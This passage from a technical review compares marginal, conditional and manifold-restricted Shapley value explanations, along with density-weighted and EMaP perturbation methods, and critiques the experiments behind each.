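| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | $\rho x_2$ |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

In the marginal column, adding $x_2$ never changes anything, so the Shapley values are $x_1$ and 0. In the conditional column, $x_2$ contributes $\rho x_2$ if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second. The conditional Shapley values are therefore

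$$\phi_1 = x_1 - \frac{\rho x_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{\rho x_2}{2}.$$

At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ with $\rho = 0.9$, the first feature gets 0.55 and the unused one 0.45. The result is stranger at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 1$, where the feature that determines the output gets 0.05 and the unused feature still gets 0.45. Such a record isn't unusual at this correlation.

Suppose $x_2$ is an applicant's sex and $x_1$ is an occupation correlated with it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a version of the example with two yes-or-no features that always agree. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average, and each feature gets a conditional value of 0.25, whether the model uses only the first feature or only the second. Someone using these values to check whether a lender's model uses sex could not tell the two models apart, and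 might reject one that doesn't use it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn of this mistake in fairness checks.

A marginal value of zero shows that a model doesn't respond to the column for sex, but it doesn't make the model fair, because the model may get the same information from other columns. The census network that Frye and colleagues retrained until sex scored zero did so. A defender of marginal values can reply that the zero was accurate, since the network had stopped responding to that column.

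Conditional values can help detect whether a model uses a feature indirectly. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They then calculated conditional values with body-mass index as a fifth feature. Body-mass index received credit, although the model had no access to it, because it is correlated with features the model uses. A conditional value could similarly reveal that a model relies on substitutes for a sensitive feature its developers left out. Chen and colleagues add that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find these substitutes.

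### Setting an input is an intervention

Janzing and colleagues base their argument on computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Pearl distinguishes between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value, which he writes as $do(X = x)$. For example, seeing someone carry an umbrella is evidence of rain, but handing them one isn't.

They apply this by separating a person's real characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the model. The real characteristics may influence one another in complicated ways, but the entered numbers don't. Each affects only the output, and a tester can overwrite any of them without changing the others. If $Y$ is the output and the tester sets the features in a coalition $S$, the average result is

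$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr],$$

which is the marginal value function. The other features keep their correlations with one another, because they come together from the same record. Only their connection with the features in $S$ is broken. Lundberg and Lee had presented this calculation as a convenient approximation to the conditional one. Janzing and colleagues argue that it was the right quantity all along, and that attempts to improve the approximation make the explanation worse.

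Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows that with two features, conditional values are the average of the values given by two opposite causal assumptions. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the credits in the example above are $x_1$ for the first feature and 0 for the second. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they are $x_1 - \rho x_2$ and $\rho x_2$. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional method treats correlation as causation in both directions at once, and recommends against using it for correlated features.

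This argument is convincing if the question is what happens when someone edits a row of the table, but less convincing for a person who wants to change their own circumstances. An applicant who finds a better-paid job will probably also have more savings a year later, but a marginal calculation leaves the savings unchanged. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) accounts for such effects by including the causal relations among the real features. The resulting values equal the marginal ones if the features are correlated only through a common cause, and the conditional ones if the features influence each other in a cycle. If one feature causes the other, they can differ from both. Marginal values, which correctly describe the causal effects of changing the program's inputs, therefore describe the effects of changing the real features only in some cases.

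Janzing and colleagues also tested the two methods on linear models, where they defined the correct score of feature $i$ as its coefficient times its distance from the average, $\alpha_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$. They ran 1,000 trials each with three and ten simulated features, and another 1,000 with features from smartphone motion sensors. The marginal values had smaller errors than the conditional values. But for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is exactly this score, so the choice of correct score determined the result in advance. The experiments show how far conditional values depart from the formula, but they can't show that an explanation should report the values it gives.

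### Which axioms conditional values break

Shapley values are appealing largely because they are provably the only scores that meet the conditions, or axioms, listed earlier. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the proof applies to the value function $v$, whereas users care about the model $f$. A feature that $f$ ignores can still change $v$ when the tester fills in missing features conditionally. The scores then satisfy every axiom for $v$ but not for $f$.

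The *dummy* axiom, which requires an unused feature to score zero, fails in this way in the examples above. It also failed for a linear model that Sundararajan and Najmi trained on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of ten features, but the other seven received nonzero conditional values.

Another axiom, *demand monotonicity*, requires that if raising a feature never lowers the model's output, raising it in a record does not lower the feature's score. Sundararajan and Najmi take $f = 100x + y$ and a dataset of three equally common records, in which $(x, y)$ is $(1, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. Going from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional value of $y$ falls from 16.1 to −7.9. It falls because $y = 0$ occurs only in a record where $x = 1$, so learning that $y$ is 0 reveals that the output is high. Someone who read these scores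 as a description of the model would conclude that raising $y$ lowers the output. The marginal value of $y$ instead rises from −0.67 to 0.33.

Their argument that conditional values break *linearity*, the condition on combined models, is weaker. In their example one model is $y^2$, the other is $x$, and they explain the record $(5, 5)$, which is so rare that it hardly affects the averages. They calculate the scores for each model using only the feature it contains, so $y$ gets 22.5 from the first model and nothing from the second, but 13.25 from the combined model. If all three calculations include both features, $y$ gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25, as linearity requires. The example does show that conditional values, unlike marginal values, depend on which unused columns the analyst includes. Chen and colleagues saw this in the survey data, where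 including body-mass index lowered the scores of the other features.

Their objection about *symmetry* applies to both methods. In the model $x_1 + x_2$, two independent features with the same value can get different scores, because the scores also depend on how common that value is for each feature. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, arguing that a value further from its average does more to explain why the output differs from its own average.

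Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to compare each record with a single reference record, or baseline, and fill in missing features from it. They proved that, under some technical conditions, only this method satisfies dummy, linearity, symmetry, demand monotonicity and a condition on units of measurement. The user chooses the baseline. If it has the same age as a rejected applicant, for example, age gets no credit and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. But the method still mixes two records, and they acknowledge that in images it is likely to produce unrealistic combinations of black and original pixels.

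### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose, because marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data".

The first is a bank that has to tell applicants why it refused them a loan. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict defaults from the records of the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced as many as ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. This was inevitable, because a feature's marginal value in a linear model is exactly how much the model's score changes when the feature is set to its average. The example still illustrates the purpose fairly, since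 applicants gain nothing from advice about a feature the model doesn't use.

The second example is a biologist who wants to know which genes determine whether a drug works, regardless of which ones a model uses. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients, but simulated the drug response as the summed activity of 40 of the 1,000 genes, plus noise, so that they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The Lasso tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest, including some that matter. Ranking the genes by conditional value found more of the 40 at every point in the list, because genes the model had dropped still received credit.

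The same experiment showed that the biologist did not need conditional values. With marginal values, an elastic net, a similar regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso did. Chen and colleagues report that this worked about as well as the Lasso with conditional values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. They conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the purpose, but that being true to the model is best for most uses of explanation methods.

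Credit risk is a harder case. Janzing and colleagues criticise *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) for trying to improve SHAP by estimating conditional values. Aas and colleagues wanted $v(S)$ to be the best estimate of the model's prediction given only the features in $S$. Under squared error, that estimate is the conditional average. This suits a risk manager, who observes customers' accounts and doesn't set their balances. If a customer's balance fluctuates a lot, the manager wants to know what that suggests about the prediction, including through what it suggests about the rest of the account.

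Aas and colleagues applied both methods to a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 summaries of customers' daily balances and transactions. Because many of these summaries are correlated, they sorted them into 12 groups and added up the scores within each. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk the most according to the conditional values and lowered it the most according to the marginal values. Both scores could be right, because customers with such accounts may generally receive high predictions even though entering that group's numbers alone into an average record would lower the prediction.

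Aas and colleagues considered the conditional explanation more trustworthy because it had been more accurate in their simulations. But they had defined the true Shapley values in those simulations as the conditional ones. The test by Janzing and colleagues assumed the other definition, so neither test can be used to choose between the two.

The disagreement has continued into 2026. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as standard in the field. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software calculate marginal values by default, and argues that the two methods estimate different quantities, neither of which is always preferable. A user who accepts the default has therefore chosen which quantity to estimate, perhaps without knowing it. Sarpong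 and Commey want studies to report the choice, which they say is often the most consequential one in a Shapley calculation.

### Unrealistic inputs can become realistic

The data manifold describes the data already collected, but a model may later be used on different data. A lender may expand to a region where occupation and income are less correlated, or a hospital may replace an instrument. Combinations of feature values that never occurred in training can then become common.

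In the example $f = x_1$, the correlation $\rho$ is a property of the data, not the model. If it drops from 0.9 to 0 after deployment, the conditional values at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ change from 0.55 and 0.45 to 1 and 0, even though the model is unchanged. The marginal values are 1 and 0 throughout. Marginal values can also reveal a weakness before it causes errors. The model $11x_1 - 10x_2$ from the previous section works correctly as long as its two columns agree, but if they are readings from two sensors and the second one fails and reports 0, the output at $x_1 = 1$ jumps from 1 to 11. The model's large marginal values indicate this weakness, but its conditional values do not. An attacker could exploit the same weakness, since an attack needn't use realistic inputs.

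This is a good reason to test models on inputs outside the training data, but a weaker reason to rely on marginal Shapley values in particular, because splicing doesn't select the combinations that a change in conditions would bring. Splicing produces sensor failures, but also pregnant men, who won't appear in a hospital's records however its patients change. A tester who expects a particular change would do better to simulate it.

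Supporters of marginal values accept that extrapolation can distort them. A follow-up paper, *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024), considers a model in which the effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$, and $x_2$ is 1 when $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the output rises by 1 for each unit of $x_1$ when $x_2 = 0$ and by 5 when $x_2 = 1$. For a record with a negative $x_1$, only the first slope should matter. But half of the spliced records combine the negative $x_1$ with $x_2 = 1$, so the marginal score of $x_1$ changes by 2 per unit instead of 1, and the score of $x_2$ changes by 1 in the opposite direction. Rozenfeld finds these offsetting terms hard to interpret and notes that they can become large.

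Two of the three researchers who made the case for interventions have also moved partway towards the opposing view. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) still holds that setting features is the correct way to measure their effect, but argues that a model is characterised mainly by its behaviour on the data manifold.

### A learned distribution is a second model

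A tester can calculate marginal values with only the model and a sample of records. Conditional values also require the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, which testers usually have to estimate. If the estimate is poor, the explanation will be wrong even if the conditional definition is the right one.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that the simplest estimate, an average over exactly matching records, can give every feature the same score whatever the model does. This happens when no other record shares any of a patient's values. Any single feature then identifies the patient, so the first feature added gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders in which features can be added makes the scores equal. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to make all ten scores equal. Including similar records in the average too avoids this, but the scores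 then depend on how similar the records have to be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide that.

More elaborate estimates have their own errors. Aas and colleagues compared several on simulated data with ten features and a skewed distribution, again measuring error against the exact conditional values. The average error was 1.18 with marginal splicing, 0.53 with a Gaussian copula estimate (which keeps each feature's own distribution but links the features as a normal distribution would), and 0.20 with the best combination of methods. Every estimate was much closer than splicing, but their errors differed by more than a factor of two. Nobody knows the exact values for real data, so users can't measure these errors directly.

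A poor estimate can even produce the unrealistic inputs that conditional values are meant to avoid. Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*, used the Gaussian copula to fill in measurements of abalones with very light shells. Some of the filled-in values fell far outside the range of the real data, because the measurements of very small animals are more tightly linked than the copula allows. A more flexible estimate, which combined many relationships between pairs of features, stayed within the range. In simulations with strongly related features and 10,000 records, this method's error was about a fifth that of the best earlier method, but it took around ten times as long as the Gaussian copula.

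Neural networks don't remove the problem. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that the surrogate network of Frye and colleagues, at its lowest possible training error, reproduces the simple average over exactly matching training records. A surrogate flexible enough to reach that minimum would therefore give every feature of a unique record the same score. In practice, restrictions on the network or its training can prevent this. The result is also less worrying for a few yes-or-no features, where many records match, than for continuous measurements. Yeh and colleagues also consider the surrogate harder to train than the original model, because it has to handle every subset of the features.

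Established software gives users little help in judging how large these errors are. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, the packages shapr and xplainfi calculate conditional values, but neither provides confidence intervals with established guarantees for its importance scores.

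## Two compromises: interventions limited to a region, and perturbations at right angles to the data

Marginal Shapley values depend on a model's outputs for impossible records, and conditional values give credit to features the model ignores. Taufiq and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues have each proposed a value function meant to avoid both problems. Both methods still splice records together, but one discards the unrealistic results and the other gives them little weight. Another method, EMaP, uses test inputs that leave the data manifold, but is meant to control the direction in which they leave.

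### Splicing records only within a region

Taufiq and colleagues call their method ManifoldShap. It splices records as a marginal calculation does, but counts only those that fall inside a chosen region $Z$ around the data:

$$v_Z(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in Z\bigr] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\,\mathbb{1}_Z(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr]}{\mathbb{P}\bigl[(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\in Z\bigr]}.$$

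Here $\mathbb{1}_Z$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. The second expression holds if setting one input doesn't change the others, as Janzing and colleagues assume.

Suppose two yes-or-no features each equal 1 in half of the records and agree in 90% of them, and the model is $f = x_1$. The value functions for the record $(1, 1)$ are as follows.

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional | ManifoldShap, all combinations in $Z$ | ManifoldShap, only matching pairs in $Z$ |
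|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of $x_2$** | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |

When $Z$ contains all four combinations, ManifoldShap equals the marginal method and the unused feature scores zero. When $Z$ leaves out the mismatched pairs, the only splice left with $x_2 = 1$ is $(1, 1)$. Fixing $x_2$ then also fixes $x_1$, and the unused feature gets even more credit than under the conditional method. Its score therefore depends on whether the user counts the mismatched pairs, which are one record in ten, as part of the data.

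Taufiq and colleagues suggest defining $Z$ as all inputs whose probability density exceeds a threshold. The threshold can be fixed directly or set so that $Z$ contains a chosen share of the data, such as 99.9%. They proved that no smaller region holds as much of the data. Both versions require an estimate of the density. A variational autoencoder gives a lower bound on the density, so a region based on that bound tends to be too small. Kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at every record and sums them, has a mean squared error that shrinks as $n^{-4/(4+D)}$ for $n$ records with $D$ features. Halving the error takes about three times as many records with two features, and over 11,000 times as many with 50. A third option is to alter real records at random and train a classifier to tell the altered ones from the originals.

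Once $Z$ is known, the tester only has to draw splices until one lands in the region, and never has to sample from a conditional distribution. But if the data lie exactly on a curved surface, random splices of continuous features will generally never land on it. The region therefore has to be thicker than the surface, and if it is only slightly thicker, the tester will reject nearly every splice.

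### What the region protects against, and what it costs

If two models differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in $Z$, their ManifoldShap value functions also differ by at most $\delta$, because each is an average of outputs at points in $Z$. Changes to the model outside $Z$ have no effect. Taufiq and colleagues proved that marginal and conditional values both lack this guarantee when $Z$ leaves out some of the data. For conditional values, the proof relies on those omitted real records. For example, if $Z$ holds 99.9% of the data and a model's output rises by 1,000 for the other 0.1%, the average output rises by 1, and so does $v(\varnothing)$. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since a user may well want to know that a model treats one real record in a thousand so differently.

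They also proved that no method of averaging outputs within $Z$ is closer to the marginal method than ManifoldShap, measured by the total variation distance between the distributions of test inputs. This supports calling ManifoldShap a compromise, but other methods are equally close. ManifoldShap discards the splices outside $Z$ and spreads their probability over the remaining splices in proportion to their weight. Any other way of adding that probability back within $Z$ would give the same distance.

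The method gives up the dummy axiom, which requires an unused feature to score zero. Taufiq and colleagues could guarantee a zero only if $Z$ is a box, meaning that the permitted range of each feature doesn't depend on the others, and correlated data don't fill a box. They defend the loss by comparing $f$ with a second model that equals $f$ inside $Z$ and 0 outside it. The second model does depend on the feature, because changing the feature can take a record out of $Z$, so a zero would be misleading for it. Since the two models are identical inside $Z$, they see no reason to insist on a zero for $f$. Frye and colleagues could defend conditional values similarly.

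In simulations, ManifoldShap gave the unused feature a low score as long as the region was large. Taufiq and colleagues drew two features with a correlation of 0.85, let the outcome equal $x_1$, and calculated values for 500 records. The unused $x_2$ received the larger score for none of the records under the marginal method, 4% under ManifoldShap and over 30% under the conditional method. They then added $5x_2$ to the model's output only outside a region holding 99.9% of the data. After this change, $x_2$ received the larger score for more than 50% of records under the marginal method and about 10% under ManifoldShap, the lowest of any method. In a similar test with up to 500 features, all correlated at 0.9, the marginal method ranked the wrong feature first for over 90% of records, while ManifoldShap ranked the right one first for over 80%.

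These experiments take the marginal values of the unaltered model as the truth, so conditional values were bound to do poorly. But they do show when ManifoldShap departs from marginal values and by how much. At a correlation of 0.99, the region was a thin strip along the diagonal, and ManifoldShap gave $x_2$ about the same scores as the conditional method did. In another simulation, where $x_2$ followed a sine wave of $x_1$, the scores of the unused feature moved away from zero once $Z$ covered only 80% of the data. The compromise therefore works best with moderate correlations, where the choice between marginal and conditional values matters least.

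Taufiq and colleagues also ran tests on real data about 6,172 criminal defendants and about crime in American communities. They built classifiers that used only race inside $Z$ and, outside it, used only two invented columns that were correlated with race. Under the marginal and conditional methods, an invented column was the top feature for more records than race was. Under ManifoldShap, race was the top feature for most records, and an invented column was the top feature for none. The test favoured ManifoldShap because it used the same region that determined which features the classifiers relied on. An auditor would have to estimate the region without knowing where a model's behaviour changes.

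### Weighting splices by their density

Yeh and colleagues avoid a sharp boundary. They fill in the missing features from a baseline record $x'$ and multiply the model's output by the probability density $p$ of the spliced record:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}})\;p(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}}).$$

An impossible splice has a density near zero, so it contributes almost nothing regardless of the model's output for it. A second version averages over many baselines.

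Yeh and colleagues derived this formula from conditions that a value function should meet, whereas the usual Shapley axioms apply to the scores. Their conditions treat the model and the density alike. For example, the value function has to ignore a feature only if the feature is irrelevant to both. Another condition, robustness, requires that if $|f_1 - f_2|\,p$ is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, the value functions of the two models differ by at most a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the models' outputs can differ by up to 1 where the density is 0.01, but by only 0.01 where the density is 1. They proved that only their formula meets all the conditions, and that conditional values fail the robustness condition.

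The drawback is that the scores explain the product $f \cdot p$. They add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$, so a feature can score highly because it makes the record more typical, even if it leaves the prediction unchanged. Taufiq and colleagues give an extreme example, with two independent standard normal features and the model $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density is proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2/2 - x_2^2/2)$, so the two $x_1$ terms cancel in the product. The model uses only $x_1$, but $x_1$ scores zero and $x_2$ receives the entire total.

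Yeh and colleagues found a milder form of the same effect in photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. They removed pixels in order of their Shapley values and measured the area under the curve of the declining output. A smaller area means that the influential pixels came earlier in the ranking.

| Value function | Area for $f \cdot p$ | Area for $f$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Density-weighted | 0.207 | 0.549 |
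| Single baseline, unweighted | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| Conditional (surrogate network) | 0.348 | 0.556 |

The density-weighted ranking was best for the product, but the unweighted baseline was best for the model's own output, so the baseline is the better choice for learning what the classifier responds to, at least by this measure.

The method needs only the density of each splice, which is easier to obtain than a conditional distribution. Yeh and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real inputs from artificial splices. If the classifier gives a probability $c$ that an input is real, the density of real data at that input is $c/(1-c)$ times the known density of the splices. Training this classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for the surrogate network.

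In the census experiment, they kept $c$ between 0.01 and 0.99 for numerical stability, so the estimated densities could differ by at most a factor of about 10,000. They first trained an income model that depended on sex, then retrained it to reverse the effect of sex for inputs away from the data while keeping over 99% of its predictions for real people the same. The average score for sex fell sharply under the marginal method, by more than half under two estimates of the conditional method, and only slightly under the density-weighted method.

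ManifoldShap uses the density only to decide whether a splice is inside the region, so it tolerates errors in the density estimate. Taufiq and colleagues varied how long they trained the density model in a simulation with 50 features. ManifoldShap ranked the correct feature first for 79% to 80% of records with the estimated densities and for 81% with the exact density. The density-weighted method did so for 10% to 18% with the estimates and 13% with the exact density, so better estimates would not have helped, and its main problem there was what it measures.

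### Leaving the data at right angles

In *EMaP*, Vu, Mai and Thai (2025) reject the idea that test inputs should stay on the manifold. Suppose the data lie along a line in a plane, and the boundary between a classifier's two classes crosses that line. Test points on the line can show where the boundary crosses it, but finding the angle of the crossing requires points off the line.

Vu and colleagues also argue that perturbations that close gaps in the data may cause behaviour the model never shows on real data, because two clouds of points are easier to separate when there is a gap between them than when they touch. They illustrate this with points arranged in a C, where the model's output rises steadily from one end to the other. Perturbations that bridge the opening of the C connect the points with the lowest outputs to those with the highest, and a linear explanation fitted there would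 be erratic.

To compare shapes, they use the discrete Gromov-Hausdorff distance. For two sets of $n$ points, $X$ and $Y$, it is

$$d_J(X, Y) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{i,j}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|\,d(x_i, x_j) - d(y_{\pi(i)}, y_{\pi(j)})\,\bigr|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all ways of pairing the points of $X$ with those of $Y$. The distance is zero if some pairing preserves every distance between points, and otherwise it is half the largest change under the best pairing. When the perturbations are small, the best pairing matches each point with its own perturbed copy.

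The theorem assumes that the data lie in a flat subspace and that every point moves by the same small distance $r$. Under these assumptions, for any perturbation at right angles to the subspace, some perturbation within it has at least as large a $d_J$ from the original data. This is because moving two points by $r$ each can change the distance between them by at most $2r$, so $d_J$ is at most $r$. A perturbation within the subspace can reach this limit by pushing two points directly apart, while one at right angles never reaches it.

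If two points are 1 apart and each moves 0.1 directly away from the other, the distance between them grows by 0.2. If they instead move in opposite directions at right angles to the line between them, the new distance is $\sqrt{1 + 0.2^2}$, or about 1.02, so it grows by only about 0.02. If they move at right angles in the same direction, it doesn't change. In general, when two points a distance $a$ apart each move by $r$, the largest change is $2r$ along the line but only about $2r^2/a$ at right angles, so the advantage of orthogonal moves grows as the steps get smaller.

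The theorem compares only worst cases. Two points that move the same way along the line also keep their distance, and the theorem doesn't cover how much a typical move within the subspace distorts the data. Vu and colleagues then conclude that orthogonal perturbations are preferable to random ones, but the proof compares orthogonal perturbations only with moves inside the subspace.

The subspace is also larger than the data manifold if the manifold curves. A circle is one-dimensional, but the flat subspace that contains it is a plane, so a move within the plane can leave the circle. A point that moves along the circle stays where real data could be. The theorem therefore doesn't show that staying on a curved manifold damages its shape.

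To study average cases, Vu and colleagues compared the data's persistent homology before and after perturbation. Persistent homology records the scales at which clusters of points merge and loops appear and fill in. For lines, circles and spirals in three-dimensional space, orthogonal noise preserved the relevant features better than noise within the subspace or ordinary Gaussian noise. It also did better than noise within the subspace on three real tables and two sets of small images, but that comparison did not include Gaussian noise.

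### How EMaP makes its samples

EMaP first learns a map from the data to two or three dimensions with UMAP, a standard method designed to keep neighbouring points together. It then chooses real records as pivots, namely the record under study and several from each class.

At each pivot $x$, the algorithm estimates the directions that run along the data. It adds random noise to the pivot many times, finds where UMAP puts each noisy copy, and fits a matrix $G_x$ that converts the low-dimensional positions back into inputs as accurately as possible. The columns of $G_x$ span a flat local subspace. EMaP then draws new noise and subtracts the part that lies in this subspace:

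$$\tilde{x} = x + \text{noise} - \text{Proj}_{G_x}(\text{noise}).$$

Finally, it runs the model on all the samples and fits a linear explanation, as LIME does. It weights each sample according to its distance from the record being explained, measured in the UMAP embedding. Vu and colleagues argue that this is better than using distance in the ambient space, where two points on neighbouring turns of a spiral are close even though they are far apart along the curve.

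The quality of the samples depends on $G_x$, and there are two reasons to doubt that it captures the tangent directions. The noisy copies used to fit it are almost entirely off the manifold. Vu and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error for flat data, but the bound includes the length of the noise's orthogonal part as a term, so it allows an error about as large as the noise. The fit also has no constant term, as they write the algorithm. Because all the noisy copies are close to $x$, an accurate fit requires the subspace to nearly contain the direction from zero to $x$, which for an image means making it all brighter or darker. That would use up one of the subspace's two or three directions.

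### What EMaP achieved

Vu and colleagues tested EMaP as a replacement for the sampling step in LIME, with 1,000 samples per explanation. For text, they used reviews of books, DVDs, kitchen goods and electronics, and a logistic regression whose nonzero coefficients gave the correct set of important words. EMaP found these words with better precision and recall than LIME on all four sets of reviews, although the two methods gave quite similar weights in the example explanations. But a test on a logistic regression can't show whether the shape of the data matters, because the model's gradient points in the same direction at every input, realistic or not.

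For images, they used handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. No correct explanation exists for these, so they relied on scores:

- **Infidelity**, the error in predicting how the output responds to a perturbation, was lower for EMaP than for every other method that treats the model as a black box. On Fashion-MNIST, some methods that use the network's internals did better.
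- **Erasing the top 20% of pixels** changed the output about as much with EMaP as with LIME on the digits, and much more on Fashion-MNIST.
- **Adding noise to all but the top 40 or 80 pixels** tested whether those pixels were enough to preserve the prediction, and EMaP scored highly on both datasets.

In the example pictures, only EMaP marked the gap at the top that distinguishes a 4 from a 9 and the space at the bottom that distinguishes trousers from a dress.

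The preprint *EMaP* (2022) also trains discriminators to tell a method's samples from real data, because a dishonest developer can use such a discriminator to hide a model's bias from an explanation method. Its ideal is for discriminators to recognise both real data and samples only about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. On images, the discriminators easily recognised samples from LIME and SHAP but did much worse with EMaP's. On two tabular datasets, LIME and SHAP samples were slightly harder to recognise than on images, and EMaP's were harder still.

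EMaP takes about four minutes to prepare the map for 60,000 images, then 1.3 to 1.5 seconds per explanation, about twice as long as LIME.

### Whether the direction explains the results

A handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and EMaP removes two or three directions from the noise. By the $d/D$ rule, removing two takes away 2/784, or 0.26%, of the noise's squared length. This changes the noise's direction by less than 3 degrees, so Gaussian noise was already almost orthogonal to those directions. But in the three-dimensional simulations, removing a plane takes away two-thirds of the squared length, so we can infer little about images from EMaP's clear advantage over Gaussian noise there.

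A small share of the noise can have a larger effect than its length suggests. Moves within the subspace change the distances between points in proportion to $r$, while orthogonal moves change them only in proportion to $r^2$, so the removed part may have caused most of the distortion. But both distortions are negligible beside the distances between images, because the noise radius for images was only $10^{-4}$ on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The model may also be especially sensitive to the removed directions. In Bordt and colleagues' experiment with generated digits, about a tenth of the gradient's squared length lay along a ten-dimensional manifold. Removing that part of the noise would discard information about how the model distinguishes real digits, which seems more likely to harm an explanation than to improve it.

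Orthogonal noise alone recovers only part of the earlier model $g = 11x_1 - 10x_2$, whose data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. At the record $(1, 1)$, the orthogonal direction is $(1, -1)$, and the output rises by 21 for each such step. The smallest linear model that fits this has coefficients $(10.5, -10.5)$. These are the arbitrary part of the gradient, and they leave out the part $(0.5, 0.5)$ that determines every prediction on real data. If we add a second pivot at $(0, 0)$, where the output is 0, comparing the two pivots shows that the output rises by 1 when both features rise by 1. This comparison supplies the missing part, and the fit becomes $(11, -10)$, which is the full model.

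The pivots probably matter even more for images. Two digits that differ from black to white in 100 pixels are 10 apart, thousands of times the size of the noise. EMaP's samples therefore form tight clusters around real images from every class, and the differences between clusters are likely to dominate the linear fit. This would explain why EMaP detected the gap at the top of the 4, since its samples include slightly noisy 9s. The preprint of *EMaP* says that pivots are used to widen the range of perturbations, and the published version adds that they make the orthogonal directions more accurate.

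The UMAP distances also depend on the pivots. Faint noise should hardly move a sample on the map, so samples around one pivot all get nearly the same weight. In effect, the distances determine which real images count as neighbours of the image under study.

The noise radius can't explain the advantage over the version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise, because Vu and colleagues used the same radius for both. It could explain part of the advantage over methods that set pixels to zero or to an average, especially in the discriminator test, because a real image with very faint noise is hard to recognise as perturbed, whatever the direction of the noise. Vu and colleagues attribute LIME's poor results on images partly to the number of samples, and say it would need far more than 1,000 to work well on single pixels.

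None of Vu and colleagues' tests of explanations separates these causes. They state that EMaP and LIME differ only in the perturbations and the distances, and credit the improvement to better perturbations, but their perturbations differ from LIME's in both direction and starting points. The tests lack a control that uses ordinary Gaussian noise with the same pivots, radius and UMAP distances. If that control matched EMaP's scores, the improvement would come from comparing real records with one another, and the orthogonal directions would be unnecessary.

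## Whether real data lie on a manifold, and whether it can be measured

ManifoldShap, conditional Shapley values and EMaP all assume that data lie in a small part of the ambient space. ManifoldShap needs a region around the data, conditional Shapley values need the distribution of the data within it, and EMaP needs the directions that run along it. Nobody can inspect a surface in 3,072 dimensions, so the evidence for this assumption is indirect, and much of it consists of estimates of intrinsic dimension.

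### Estimating dimension from distances between neighbours

Suppose we draw a ball of radius $r$ around a data point and count the other points inside. If the data fill a line evenly, doubling $r$ doubles the count. On a flat sheet the count rises fourfold, and on a $d$-dimensional manifold it rises by a factor of $2^d$. The count therefore grows in proportion to $r^d$, where the exponent $d$ is the dimension.

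When $d$ is large, nearly all the points in the ball are close to its edge. With $d = 20$, fewer than one in a million lie within half the radius, so a point's nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it. The maximum-likelihood estimator that Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004 relies on this. If $T_j(x)$ is the distance from the point $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from $k$ neighbours is

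$$\hat d_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

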